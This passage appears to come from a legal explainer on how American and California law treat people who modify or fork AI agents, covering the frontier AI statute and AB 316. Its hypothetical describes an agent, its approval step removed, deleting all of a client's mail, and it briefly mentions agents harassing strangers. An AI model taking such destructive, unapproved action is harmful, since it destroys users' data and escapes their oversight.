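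### American law

No US federal statute seems to deal specifically with modified agents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computing used for retraining counts toward that total, so the law can cover a modified model but not a modified scaffold.

Another California law, AB 316, is more relevant to forks because it covers people who modify an AI system, as well as those who develop or use one. Since January 2026, if they are sued over harm the system allegedly caused, they can't argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Suppose a consultant forks an agent, removes the approval step and runs it on a client's mailbox, where it deletes all the mail. The consultant can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose to do so on its own.

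The law doesn't require the consultant to keep the approval step. The client would still have to prove the rest of the case, including that the consultant was careless, though a record showing that the consultant deliberately deleted a safety check would help prove carelessness. A stranger harassed by somebody's agent could rely on the same law, but would first have to find out who was running it.
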